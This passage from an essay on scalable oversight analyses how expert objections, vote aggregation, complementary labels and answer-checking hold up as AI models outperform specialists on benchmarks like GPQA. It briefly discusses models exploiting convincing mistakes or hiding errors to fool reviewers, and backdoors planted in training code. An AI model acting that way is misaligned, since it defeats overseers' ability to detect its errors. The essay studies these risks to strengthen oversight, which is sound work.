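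Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023), in *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, criticised Barnett and colleagues for merging different names for the correct diagnosis but not different names for the same wrong one, which split the wrong votes and favoured the right answer. They matched all the names automatically against a medical dictionary and repeated the analysis on 1,333 of the cases. Accuracy was 46% for one person and 76% for ten. Both figures are lower than in the earlier study, partly because the software discarded diagnoses it couldn't match, but the gain from combining ten people's diagnoses is still large.

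Voting works well for diagnosis because there are thousands of possible wrong answers, and mistaken doctors often choose different ones. Experts judging whether a model's answer is right or wrong have only two options, so all those who are mistaken vote the same way. The smaller gains calculated for two-option votes are therefore a better guide to oversight than the gains in diagnosis.

### Estimating reliability without a key

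When experts' votes count equally, the majority can be less accurate than the best expert. Suppose Anna is right 80% of the time and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, independently and on questions with two options. The majority is right only 74% of the time, so a developer would do better to listen to Anna alone. But the developer would have to know that Anna is the most accurate, and nobody can score the three without an answer key.

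*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method, developed with patient records in mind, for estimating each judge's reliability from the verdicts alone. As *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes it, each item has a true category that nobody observes, and each judge has an error matrix, a table of how likely that judge is to give each verdict for each true category. The computer can start by treating the majority verdicts as true and estimating every judge's error matrix from them. It then re-estimates each item's category, giving more weight to the judges who look reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

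The information comes from how often the judges agree. In the two-option case, let *c* = 2*p* − 1 for each judge, so that *c* is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is never wrong. If two judges err independently and agree on a share *a* of the questions, then 2*a* − 1 equals the product of their two values of *c*. Three judges give three such equations, and solving them for Anna gives

*c*(Anna)² = (2*a*(Anna, Ben) − 1) × (2*a*(Anna, Carl) − 1) / (2*a*(Ben, Carl) − 1).

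Anna agrees with Ben on 56% of questions and with Carl on 56%, and Ben and Carl agree on 52%. The formula gives 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.04 = 0.36, so *c* = 0.6 and Anna's estimated accuracy is 80%, which matches her true accuracy. The only extra assumption needed is that the judges are better than chance, because three judges who are usually wrong could agree at the same rates.

Now suppose that Ben and Carl learned from the same flawed textbook and always give the same answer. Each is still right 60% of the time and still agrees with Anna on 56% of questions, but the formula now gives an estimated accuracy of 56% for Anna and 100% for Ben and Carl. The best judge is ranked last, and a vote weighted by these estimates would follow Ben and Carl.

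Hard questions can cause the same problem without a textbook. In the last row of the table above, the experts find the same questions easy and the same ones impossible, so they always agree, and the method would rate them all as perfect.

Language models often share training data, so their errors can be correlated too, and the algebra of combining their verdicts is the same as for people. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tries to count a group of models with correlated errors as roughly one vote. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that without assumptions about how errors depend on each other, the verdicts give only upper and lower bounds on the judges' accuracy.

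Knowing which judges share errors would help, but this is hard to work out from their verdicts. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated medical tests with overlapping errors. Accuracy estimates improved substantially when the model specified which tests were linked. However, earlier studies they cite found that the usual statistical checks do not reliably detect such links.

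Even so, another simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that pooling test results on a false assumption of independence gave much better estimates than treating one imperfect test as the truth. An answer key that rests on one author's word is imperfect in a similar way.

### Dividing a question among specialists

All these methods assume that each expert can attempt the whole question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that no single expert can answer because they span several fields. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out a heart problem. Yin and colleagues call a judgement that an option is wrong a complementary label.

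In this scheme, each of a question's *K* options belongs to a different specialist's field. The developer picks one specialist at random for each question and asks only whether the option in that field is correct. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option, and the random choice makes every wrong option equally likely to be ruled out.

Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions for which the developer has only a "no", and on 40 of them it picks the option that the specialist ruled out. These 40 answers are certainly wrong. A wrong answer has a one in three chance of landing on the ruled-out option, so the model probably gave about 120 wrong answers. Its estimated accuracy is 180 out of 300, or 60%. In general, if *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, then

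estimated accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

Here *q* = 260/300 ≈ 0.867, so the estimate is 3 × 0.867 − 2 = 0.60. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples, even though nobody learns the answer to any of the 300 questions.

Complementary labels give less precise estimates than ordinary labels. When a model is right 60% of the time on questions with four options, it takes about 4.3 complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. The 300 complementary labels in the example therefore leave a standard error of about six percentage points, twice that of 300 ordinary labels. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes 71 complementary labels to match one ordinary label.

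Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on several question sets, including GPQA, with a small OpenAI model. On GPQA, the model scored 59.5% against the full answer key. The estimates averaged 64.2% from samples of 120 ordinary labels and 59.2% from samples of 120 complementary labels. The complementary estimate was closer only by luck, since its standard error was more than twice as large. A weighted combination of both kinds of label came within a point of the full-key score on the other three standard benchmarks, but was off by more than five points on GPQA.

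Complementary labels also guided two programs that search for better ways of organising a model's work on a problem. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, on a mathematics set and on a set of medical abstracts. So partial labels can be used to improve systems as well as to evaluate them.

The researchers generated each "no" from the answer key rather than asking human specialists, so every label was correct. Real specialists will sometimes rule out the right answer, which distorts the accuracy estimate most when the model is good. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and 5% of the "no" labels wrongly exclude the correct option. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the formula estimates the model's accuracy at 81%. Yin and colleagues mention variants of the method for biased and noisy labels but did not test them here.

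The scheme also requires answer options that match different fields of expertise. This works for a list of diseases, or for a software fault that must lie in one of several components, where each component's engineers can check their own. A typical GPQA question doesn't fit, because its four options might be four molecules that the same chemist would have to tell apart.

### Discussion instead of voting

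Voting fails when only one expert knows the decisive fact, because the others can outvote them. Discussion can fix this by letting that expert show the others the evidence. Something similar happened in the review of Humanity's Last Exam, where confirming an answer sometimes depended on an old paper that only one reviewer knew.

Discussion also gives a confident but mistaken expert the chance to persuade everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that members who share their sources become more alike, so their errors coincide more, but each of them also has more information. Sharing should usually improve judgement, it says, except when people share misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. A diverse group has more to gain because its members have more to tell each other.

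Team discussion is routine in hospitals, but Barnett and colleagues found little evidence on how much it improves diagnosis. In the two studies of family doctors, confidence was a weak guide to accuracy on the written cases and no guide with the actors, and experience didn't help in either study. These results indirectly suggest that a discussion in which people defer to the most confident or most senior member would probably help little and might spread that person's errors.

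Shared information, however, did not undermine voting. In some conditions, the doctors studied by Blanchard and colleagues saw a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses early in the consultation. In the study with actors, the list raised individual accuracy from 48% to 57% and reduced the number of cases in which voting did harm from five to two. The list gave doctors more possibilities to consider, whereas a colleague who announces a conclusion may lead them to consider fewer.

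Discussion seems most likely to correct errors when the right answer is easy to recognise once someone has explained it, as with a slip in a calculation or a missing reference. It is riskier when the question depends on judgement and nobody can demonstrate the answer. In both cases, agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who never spoke. A developer can keep both kinds of evidence by having each expert record a private verdict before the discussion.

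## What an expert's objection is worth when the model is more accurate

In the simplest comparison between an expert and a model, the expert answers a four-option question without seeing the model's answer, then rejects that answer if it differs from their own. Experts who can read the model's reasoning have a different task, and their error rates may be quite different.

The *catch rate* is the share of the model's wrong answers that the overseer rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of the model's right answers that the overseer rejects. Both follow from the overseer's accuracy, *h*, if we assume that the overseer does equally well on the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, and that the overseer's errors spread evenly over the three wrong options.

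When the model is right, the overseer rejects its answer exactly when the overseer is wrong:

false alarm rate = 1 − *h*.

When the model is wrong, the overseer lets the answer through only by choosing the same wrong option, which happens in a third of the cases where the overseer errs:

catch rate = 1 − (1 − *h*) / 3.

An expert who is right 65% of the time therefore catches 88% of the model's wrong answers and rejects 35% of its right ones. A non-expert who is right 34% of the time catches 78% and rejects 66%. A high catch rate means little by itself, because someone who picks options at random catches 75% of the wrong answers but also rejects 75% of the right ones.

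The developer mostly wants to know how likely the model is to be wrong once an overseer has objected. If the model's accuracy is *m*, Bayes' theorem gives

chance that an objection is justified = (1 − *m*) × catch rate / [(1 − *m*) × catch rate + *m* × false alarm rate].

"Justified" here means that the model's answer is wrong, even if the overseer's own answer is wrong too.

### The same expert against a better model

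When GPQA came out in 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). At that accuracy, a model answering 1,000 questions gets 610 wrong and 390 right. The expert rejects 539 of the wrong answers and 137 of the right ones, so 80% of the expert's objections are justified.

The leading models now score about 95%. Such a model gives 50 wrong answers to 1,000 questions, and the expert rejects 44 of them. But the expert also rejects 333 of the 950 right answers, so only 12% of the objections are justified. The expert's skill at chemistry hasn't changed, but the model makes fewer errors and gives many more right answers, 35% of which the expert still rejects.

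| Model's accuracy | Expert objects: model is wrong | Expert agrees: model is right | Non-expert objects: model is wrong | Non-expert agrees: model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 80% | 78% | 65% | 50% |
| 77% | 43% | 95% | 26% | 84% |
| 95% | 12% | 99% | 6% | 97% |

An objection multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by the catch rate divided by the false alarm rate. This factor is about 2.5 for the expert and about 1.2 for the non-expert, regardless of the model's accuracy. If a model is 95% accurate, a non-expert's objection therefore raises the chance of an error from 5% to only 6%, which is hardly worth half an hour of searching.

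If an expert is right 65% of the time, most of their objections are mistaken once the model's accuracy passes about 72%. When the model is 95% accurate, even an expert who is right 90% of the time is mistaken in two out of three objections, and an expert needs an accuracy of almost 95% before half of their objections are justified.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows something similar with real disagreements. Physicists reviewed questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt according to the recorded answers, and checked whether the model was actually wrong. Across four question sets, it was wrong on 12 of 250 questions. In 95 cases the fault lay with the grading software, which, for example, gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the recorded answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same number. A human expert would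 rarely make that mistake, so the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam is a fairer comparison, since the grader was at fault in only 4 of 98 cases there. The model was wrong in 8 of the 98, and the other 86 questions had a wrong answer key or flawed or ambiguous wording. If the recorded answers, which specialists wrote in advance, are treated as expert objections to the model's answers, about one in twelve of those objections was clearly justified.

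### How models passed the experts on GPQA

Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a model-testing company's results table, shows how quickly scores rose. GPT-3.5 scored 31%, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 92% in November 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, still led the table on 1 September with 95.45%. OpenAI's o1 had already passed the expert score that OpenAI measured, with 77.3% in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' page.

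Evaluators have largely stopped using GPQA to compare leading models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called it "clearly saturated" in May. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index on 4 September. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at two to three points, so the order of the top few models means little.

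Differences in how evaluators run a model matter much more. GPT-5.1 scored 65% when Inspect Evals tested it in December 2025 but 87% in Vals AI's table, presumably because it reasoned for longer there. If an expert who is 65% accurate objects to the model's answer, the objection is justified 58% of the time at the lower model score but only 28% of the time at the higher one. To interpret an objection, a developer therefore has to know the model's accuracy under the settings in use.

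Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI's 93% for Claude Fable 5 came from a run that passed refused questions to an older Claude model, and the score falls below 60% if refusals count as failures. The higher figure is more useful for oversight, because people can see that a model has refused to answer without an expert's help.

### Agreement and overruling

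The verdict of an expert who is right 65% of the time still provides a lot of information about the answers of a model that is right 95% of the time. Of 1,000 answers, the expert agrees with 623, and only about 6 of those are wrong. The other 377 contain 44 of the model's 50 errors. A developer could release the first group, which is 99% reliable, and investigate the second. An expert's accuracy is therefore not a strict upper limit on what the expert and the model can establish together.

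If the expert overrules the model whenever they disagree, the final answer is always the expert's, and accuracy drops from 95% to 65%. In the 377 disagreements, the model is right 333 times, the expert 32 times, and neither 12 times.

Agreement among several experts could justify overriding the model if their errors were independent. When two experts pick the same alternative to the model's answer, the model has a 37% chance of being wrong, so it is still more likely to be right. When three do, that chance rises to 75%. A developer who replaced the model's answer only when three experts agreed on an alternative would raise accuracy from 95% to 95.9%. This gain is complementarity, but it is less than one percentage point and requires three experts on every question.

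In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a cheaper scheme, in which a person and an AI system answer separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They used existing data from ten sets of two-option tasks, such as spotting skin cancer, deepfake videos and false headlines. The scheme was more accurate on all ten than giving people the AI's advice and letting them decide, and the pooled difference was 4.45 points.

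The AI systems in those tasks were right only 77% of the time, though. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the scheme's accuracy when errors are independent. If each person is right 65% of the time, the scheme beats the AI alone only when the AI's accuracy is below 77.5%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the scheme is right only 85% of the time, because two people who make the same mistake can outvote the AI.

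In bail decisions, judges do overrule a predictive algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Someone who objects at random is as likely to object when the model is right as when it is wrong. But the working-paper version adds that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A developer who can find out later which objections were justified might therefore do well to let only the few overseers with good records overrule the model.

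### Shared errors

The calculation assumes that the questions the model gets wrong are no harder for the expert than any others, which is probably false given the data from Berger and colleagues. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If human and AI errors were unrelated, the second person would have been right equally often in both situations.

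Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They compared laypeople's majority answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions from eight sources, including GPQA Diamond. The majority was right on 50% of questions and the model on 69%. If their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right and the model wrong on about 15% of questions, but this happened on only 8.9%. Some of the overlap arises because the sources vary in difficulty, and both people and the model make more errors on the harder ones. That doesn't help an overseer much, since real work also mixes easy and hard questions.

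An expert is more likely to share some of the model's errors than others. Ansari and colleagues examined questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept getting wrong after they had corrected the materials. In one, the model found the right symmetry factors for three diagrams (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. An expert has no particular reason to make the same slip, so it seems fair there to assume that the expert's errors are independent of the model's. In another, the model took a minus sign from a paper on a related quantity, for which the sign was correct. An expert who consulted the same paper could easily make the same mistake.

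The assumption that errors spread evenly over the wrong options is also doubtful. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) analysed the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Their analysis allows for a wrong option so attractive that models choose the recorded answer less often than they would by guessing at random. Such an option may also attract people.

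Suppose a model is 95% accurate and its wrong answers are always the ones that mistaken experts would choose. The expert's catch rate then falls from 88% to 65%, and the number of errors the expert misses rises from 6 to about 18 per 1,000 questions. The expert's approval is still some evidence that an answer is right, since 97% of approved answers are right, compared with 95% of all the model's answers. This example assumes that the expert is as accurate on the questions the model gets wrong as on the rest.

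The results are worse if the model's errors also fall on the questions that experts find hardest. Suppose the expert is right on only 20% of the questions the model misses and chooses the model's wrong option on 70% of them, while still averaging 65% overall. The catch rate is then 30%, just below the false alarm rate of 33%. An objection would make it slightly *less* likely that the model is wrong, and the answers the expert approved would be no more reliable than the model's answers in general. A model that had learned which mistakes experts find convincing could produce this result without being any less accurate. Its GPQA score would not reveal the problem, because convincing and unconvincing wrong answers are scored the same.

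### Confidence

An average accuracy of 65% also doesn't show how the expert's accuracy varies with confidence. An expert with that average might feel confident on half the questions and be right on 90% of those, but only 40% of the rest. If the model is 95% accurate on both halves, a confident objection is justified 34% of the time and a hesitant one 7%, so it makes sense to investigate confident objections first.

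To overrule the model, the expert needs a stronger kind of confidence, one at which they are right more than 95% of the time. A chemist who has made the compound in question and measured its properties can have this confidence. If experts are right in 99% of such cases, 84% of their objections are justified. But people are often sure without such grounds, as the studies of family doctors showed.

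Xu and colleagues tested whether confidence could be used to choose between a person's answer and a model's. A computer adjusted both sides' stated confidence to match their past accuracy, then chose one answer for each question. The best rule for choosing raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to detect reliably. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was one question out of 88. Picking the correct answer whenever either side had it would have raised overall accuracy to almost 78%, but the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the results could be quite different with experts, who should at least recognize more often when they know something.

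Agreement among several judges can substitute for confidence, but not reliably. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) examines when outputs from AI helpers should replace a model's majority answer, and counts how many overrides correct a wrong answer and how many spoil a right one. With helpers more accurate than the original model, 84% of overrides were corrections when the rule required seven matching outputs, but only 54% when it required eight. If the helpers had erred independently, the stricter rule should have raised this share. The drop may be partly chance, since few cases pass such a strict rule, but it is a reason to be careful with the 75% calculated above for three experts.

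### Rare and costly errors

An objection that is right one time in eight can still be worth acting on. Suppose that releasing a wrong answer is *L* times as bad as withholding a right one. If an expert who is right 65% of the time objects to an answer from a model that is right 95% of the time, withholding the answer is better when *L* is above 7.5. If the expert agrees with the model, withholding is better only when *L* is above 106. Between those values, the developer should withhold the answer if the expert objects and release it if the expert agrees. A wrong drug dose may well be 50 times as bad as a delay, which puts it in the range where the expert's verdict is useful. For a non-expert, that range is much narrower, from about 16 to 29.

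If an error is less than 7.5 times as bad as a delay, the developer should release everything and save the expert's fee. If it is more than 106 times as bad, even the expert's approval isn't enough, and the developer needs more opinions or a different kind of check.

Rare errors also make it hard for experts to stay careful. At 99% accuracy, only one in forty of the expert's objections is justified, and few people will keep working carefully if they are told every week that they were wrong. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, mainly because of the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a worse AI, depending on people's effort and skill. The formula keeps the catch rate fixed as the model improves, but the rate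 will fall if overseers put in less effort, just as the remaining errors become harder to find.

### What passing the expert baseline establishes

OpenAI's recruited experts scored 69.7% on Diamond, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.45%. Neither sampling error nor the few doubtful answer keys in Diamond can explain a gap of about 26 points. If one of those experts, working alone under the same conditions, disagreed with a current model on a Diamond question, the model would more likely be right.

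OpenAI's announcement of o1's result says that the model was better than a PhD holder at some problems a PhD holder would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable in all respects. Within GPQA, o1 scored 93% in physics but 65% in chemistry. If experts were right 65% of the time in both subjects, a physicist's objection to o1 would be justified 16% of the time and a chemist's 58%. So although o1 was more accurate than the experts overall, a developer would have been right to take most of the chemists' objections seriously.

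A model's score on public questions may also overstate how well it does on new ones, since it may have seen the questions and answers in training. Artificial Analysis now gives private test material 40% of the weight in its index, double the previous share, to make scores harder to game. If a model that scores 95% on Diamond were right on only 85% of new questions, 31% of the objections from an expert who is right 65% of the time would be justified, instead of 12%.

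Wrong answer keys shift the estimate in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 9 of the 198 questions. If the seven doubtful keys are all wrong and account for seven of those misses, the model missed 2 of the 191 sound questions. Its true accuracy would be about 99%, and fewer than 3% of the expert's objections would be justified. If experts' accuracy on sound questions is 72%, as the earlier estimate suggests, the share of justified objections would be only slightly higher.

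These scores also change how GPQA can be used in sandwiching experiments. The recorded answers can still grade a leading model on most Diamond questions, but a new specialist who answered the same questions alone could not, because most of their disagreements with the model would come from the specialist's own mistakes.

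## Checking a finished answer compared with answering the question

GPQA's expert validators had to find the answers themselves. An overseer of a language model usually has a job that looks easier, because the model supplies an answer and its reasoning, and the overseer only has to decide whether to accept it. If checking is easier than solving, the validators' 65% accuracy understates how well experts can supervise a model. But seeing the model's answer can also sway the overseer, in which case 65% could be an overestimate.

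### The argument that checking is easier

In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that divides RSA-260, a 260-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The search took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines, and would have cost some $414,000 at market prices, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Confirming the answer takes one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* points out. The check doesn't depend on how Lu found the number, so people could confirm the answer even though Lu's first account of the method was a joke about paper and pencil.

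Jan Leike generalises from cases like this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), which argues that evaluation is easier than generation in most fields. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they could never build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. (Whether it leaks its users' passwords is harder to see.)

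Leike's example closest to expert oversight is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. When two committees judged the same papers separately, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time, but they would have agreed 62.5% of the time if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. The actual agreement is still well above chance, with about one hour of checking per 80 hours of writing. However, agreement between committees doesn't show that the accepted papers were correct.

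The argument also has a formal version. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most of them believe that many of these problems are hard to solve. But NP includes only problems with quickly checkable solutions, so we can't use it to determine whether a diagnosis or a chemistry answer is quick to check. For some tasks, checking is harder than answering. For example, a one-line program that eventually stops is easy to write, but no general method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

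An overseer can partly avoid that problem by sending back any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a clearer one. This works if a clearer version exists. The overseer will also reject some correct work, so the false alarm rate rises along with the catch rate.

### When the checker lacks a fact

Suppose a chemistry question depends on whether a certain protein binds zinc. A model's answer includes the claim that it does, and the rest of the derivation is correct. A chemist who doesn't know the protein can follow every step without finding a mistake, and the answer will still be wrong if the protein doesn't bind zinc. The chemist has to look the fact up, measure it or trust the model's claim.

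Leike gives several exceptions of this kind. People who buy nutritional supplements can't tell whether a pill contains what's listed on the label, because that takes laboratory equipment, and so many low-quality products are sold. Someone reviewing the code that trains an AI model would miss a backdoor planted through the random numbers used in training, unless they knew this was possible. If a program might be malicious, the reviewer can't simply run it to see what happens. Leike thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the program than to find a hidden flaw in it.

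Experts don't always look facts up even when they could. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested an AI system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but when it gave full citations, only one deliberately checked them. The others found wrong citations by accident.

What happens to the facts that nobody checks depends on the checker's habits, and a small model makes this clear. Suppose the checker can tell whether an answer is right on a share *k* of questions, and accepts a share *d* of the answers to the rest. Then

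false alarm rate = (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*)

catch rate = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *d*).

The difference between the two rates is *k*, whatever the value of *d*. So when a checker becomes more suspicious, the share of wrong answers they reject and the share of right answers they reject rise by the same number of percentage points.

A GPQA expert who answers blind fits this model with *k* = 0.53, the validators' accuracy corrected for guessing. On the other 47% of questions, the expert guesses and picks the AI's option a quarter of the time, so *d* = 0.25. These values give a catch rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 35%, the same as for the blind expert in the earlier comparison.

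If the same expert, with the same knowledge of chemistry, sees the model's answer and accepts everything they can't fault, so that *d* = 1, the catch rate drops to 53% and the false alarm rate to zero. If the model is right 95% of the time, out of 1,000 answers this expert finds about 27 of the 50 errors and rejects no right answers. The blind expert finds 44 errors but also rejects 333 right answers.

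Checking is easier than solving in a way that helps oversight only if seeing the solution raises *k*. It often will, because people can recognise a good argument they would never have thought of. But a convincing argument for a wrong answer can make an expert doubt something they knew, which lowers *k*.

### Wrong answers with convincing explanations

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026) tested whether explanations help people check answers. Participants without special training judged whether an AI system had correctly extracted facts from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had a language model's explanation supporting the answer.

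The passages saved time, and people who used them judged about as accurately as those with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the wrong answers. This happened even though the explanations included some where the model did not follow its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

This shows that an explanation is a poor substitute for the source, but not that an explanation is worse than none. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested the second claim with specialists. In the study, 101 American radiologists received 20 cases each. One group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five possible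 diagnoses with short justifications.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time. They followed it 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, so the reasoning did no measurable harm. With the ranked list, they adopted the model's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. The list may have been so persuasive because it looks like the careful comparison that doctors are trained to make. But GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could account for much of the difference.

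Overall, the group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. But some of the gain must have come from GPT-4 being right more often, on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect.

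A wrong suggestion can mislead experts even when it comes with no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review calls it plausible that fluent language makes the problem worse, but reports no study that tested this directly.

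Training in AI use doesn't prevent the effect either. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors, and the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 points lower than the other doctors', after adjustment. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 37 points lower. Because the trial compared bad advice with good advice, it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than none.

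A warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another trial in which three of six recommendations were wrong. Some of the 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The signal came from three other language models, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of the accuracy figure.

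### The five FindTheFlaws datasets

To measure how well people or models check an answer, researchers need solutions whose errors are known. FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains such solutions for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on formal logic. Very few people can read Lojban, so researchers can easily find judges who know less about it than a model does.

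Each dataset pairs questions with long solutions, some correct and some flawed, and experts have either confirmed each solution or identified what is wrong with it. The science questions are the GPQA Diamond questions whose solutions specialists had reviewed. A model made all the errors in the medical set, while other sets include errors inserted deliberately. Specialists confirmed that both kinds of errors were real.

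The annotations can be used to test whether a model can tell that a solution contains an error or, in a harder test, whether it can say what the error is or where it occurs. A model can't pass the harder test by flagging every solution as wrong. Recchia and colleagues used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide whether a model's description of an error matched the expert's. They acknowledge that this could bias the results, and that scores depended partly on how the request was phrased.

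Locating an error is hard to score even when the checker knows the right answer. For the mathematics and science sets, the researchers replaced the expert baseline with a substitute based on people who knew both the correct and the flawed answer, and the location of some errors was still ambiguous. If step 3 of a derivation leaves out a condition that the conclusion in step 5 needs, one expert might mark step 3 and another step 5, though both understood the problem. A model can therefore score low on locating errors even when it saw what was wrong.

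On most datasets, the leading models of early 2025 matched or beat the human baselines, which Recchia and colleagues call conservative. Experts still did better than the best model on some combinations of dataset and test. They were strongest on short programs, where they rejected about 98% of the flawed solutions and only 1% of the correct ones. In medicine, the corresponding figures were about 44% and 8%.

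The difference between checking a program and checking a medical answer fits the distinction between steps and facts. A short program contains nearly everything needed to check it, and a programmer can trace it line by line. A medical answer depends on facts about diseases and drugs that the answer doesn't include, and on standards of practice that differ between countries.

None of the errors came from a model that was trying to hide them, and Recchia and colleagues suggest adding deliberately hidden errors in future. Training on human approval can push a model toward hiding errors because, as a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues, it rewards answers that fool the reviewer as well as good answers.

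### Clinicians who saw GPT-4's answers

The medical results came from clinicians to whom Recchia and colleagues gave 319 exam questions. The clinicians could see GPT-4's answers, so they were checking as much as answering. Only 20% of those answers matched the key, so a clinician who rejected all of them would have been right to do so 80% of the time.

The clinicians often agreed with the model. One clinician learned partway through that the model did badly on this set of questions. Before learning this, the clinician agreed with the model on 69.1% of questions and matched the answer key on 46%. Afterwards, the clinician agreed with the model on 57.6% and matched the key on 58%.

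Those figures are enough to estimate how often the clinician accepted a wrong answer. Assume that GPT-4 matched the key on 20% of questions both before and after the warning. Let *x* be the share of questions on which the clinician, the model and the key all agree, which can't be more than 20%. On the 80% of questions where the model and the key differ, the clinician could side with one or the other but not with both. Before the warning, therefore,

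(46 − *x*) + (69.1 − *x*) ≤ 80,

and so *x* is at least 17.55. That leaves between 49.1% and 51.6% of all questions on which the clinician agreed with the model against the key. As a share of the model's wrong answers, this is 61% to 64%. The catch rate was thus only 36% to 39%, and the false alarm rate at most about 12%.

The same calculation for the period after the warning gives a catch rate of 50% to 53%, with a false alarm rate of at most 11%. The warning, a single piece of information about the model's record, raised the catch rate by roughly 14 points and seems to have caused few or no extra false alarms. The clinician still accepted about half of the wrong answers from a model they knew to be unreliable here. This was one person, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

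For the medical set as a whole, a catch rate of 44% and a false alarm rate of 8% give *k* = 0.36 and *d* of about 0.88. Under the model above, on about a third of the questions the clinicians could tell whether GPT-4's answer was right, and on the rest they accepted it seven times out of eight.

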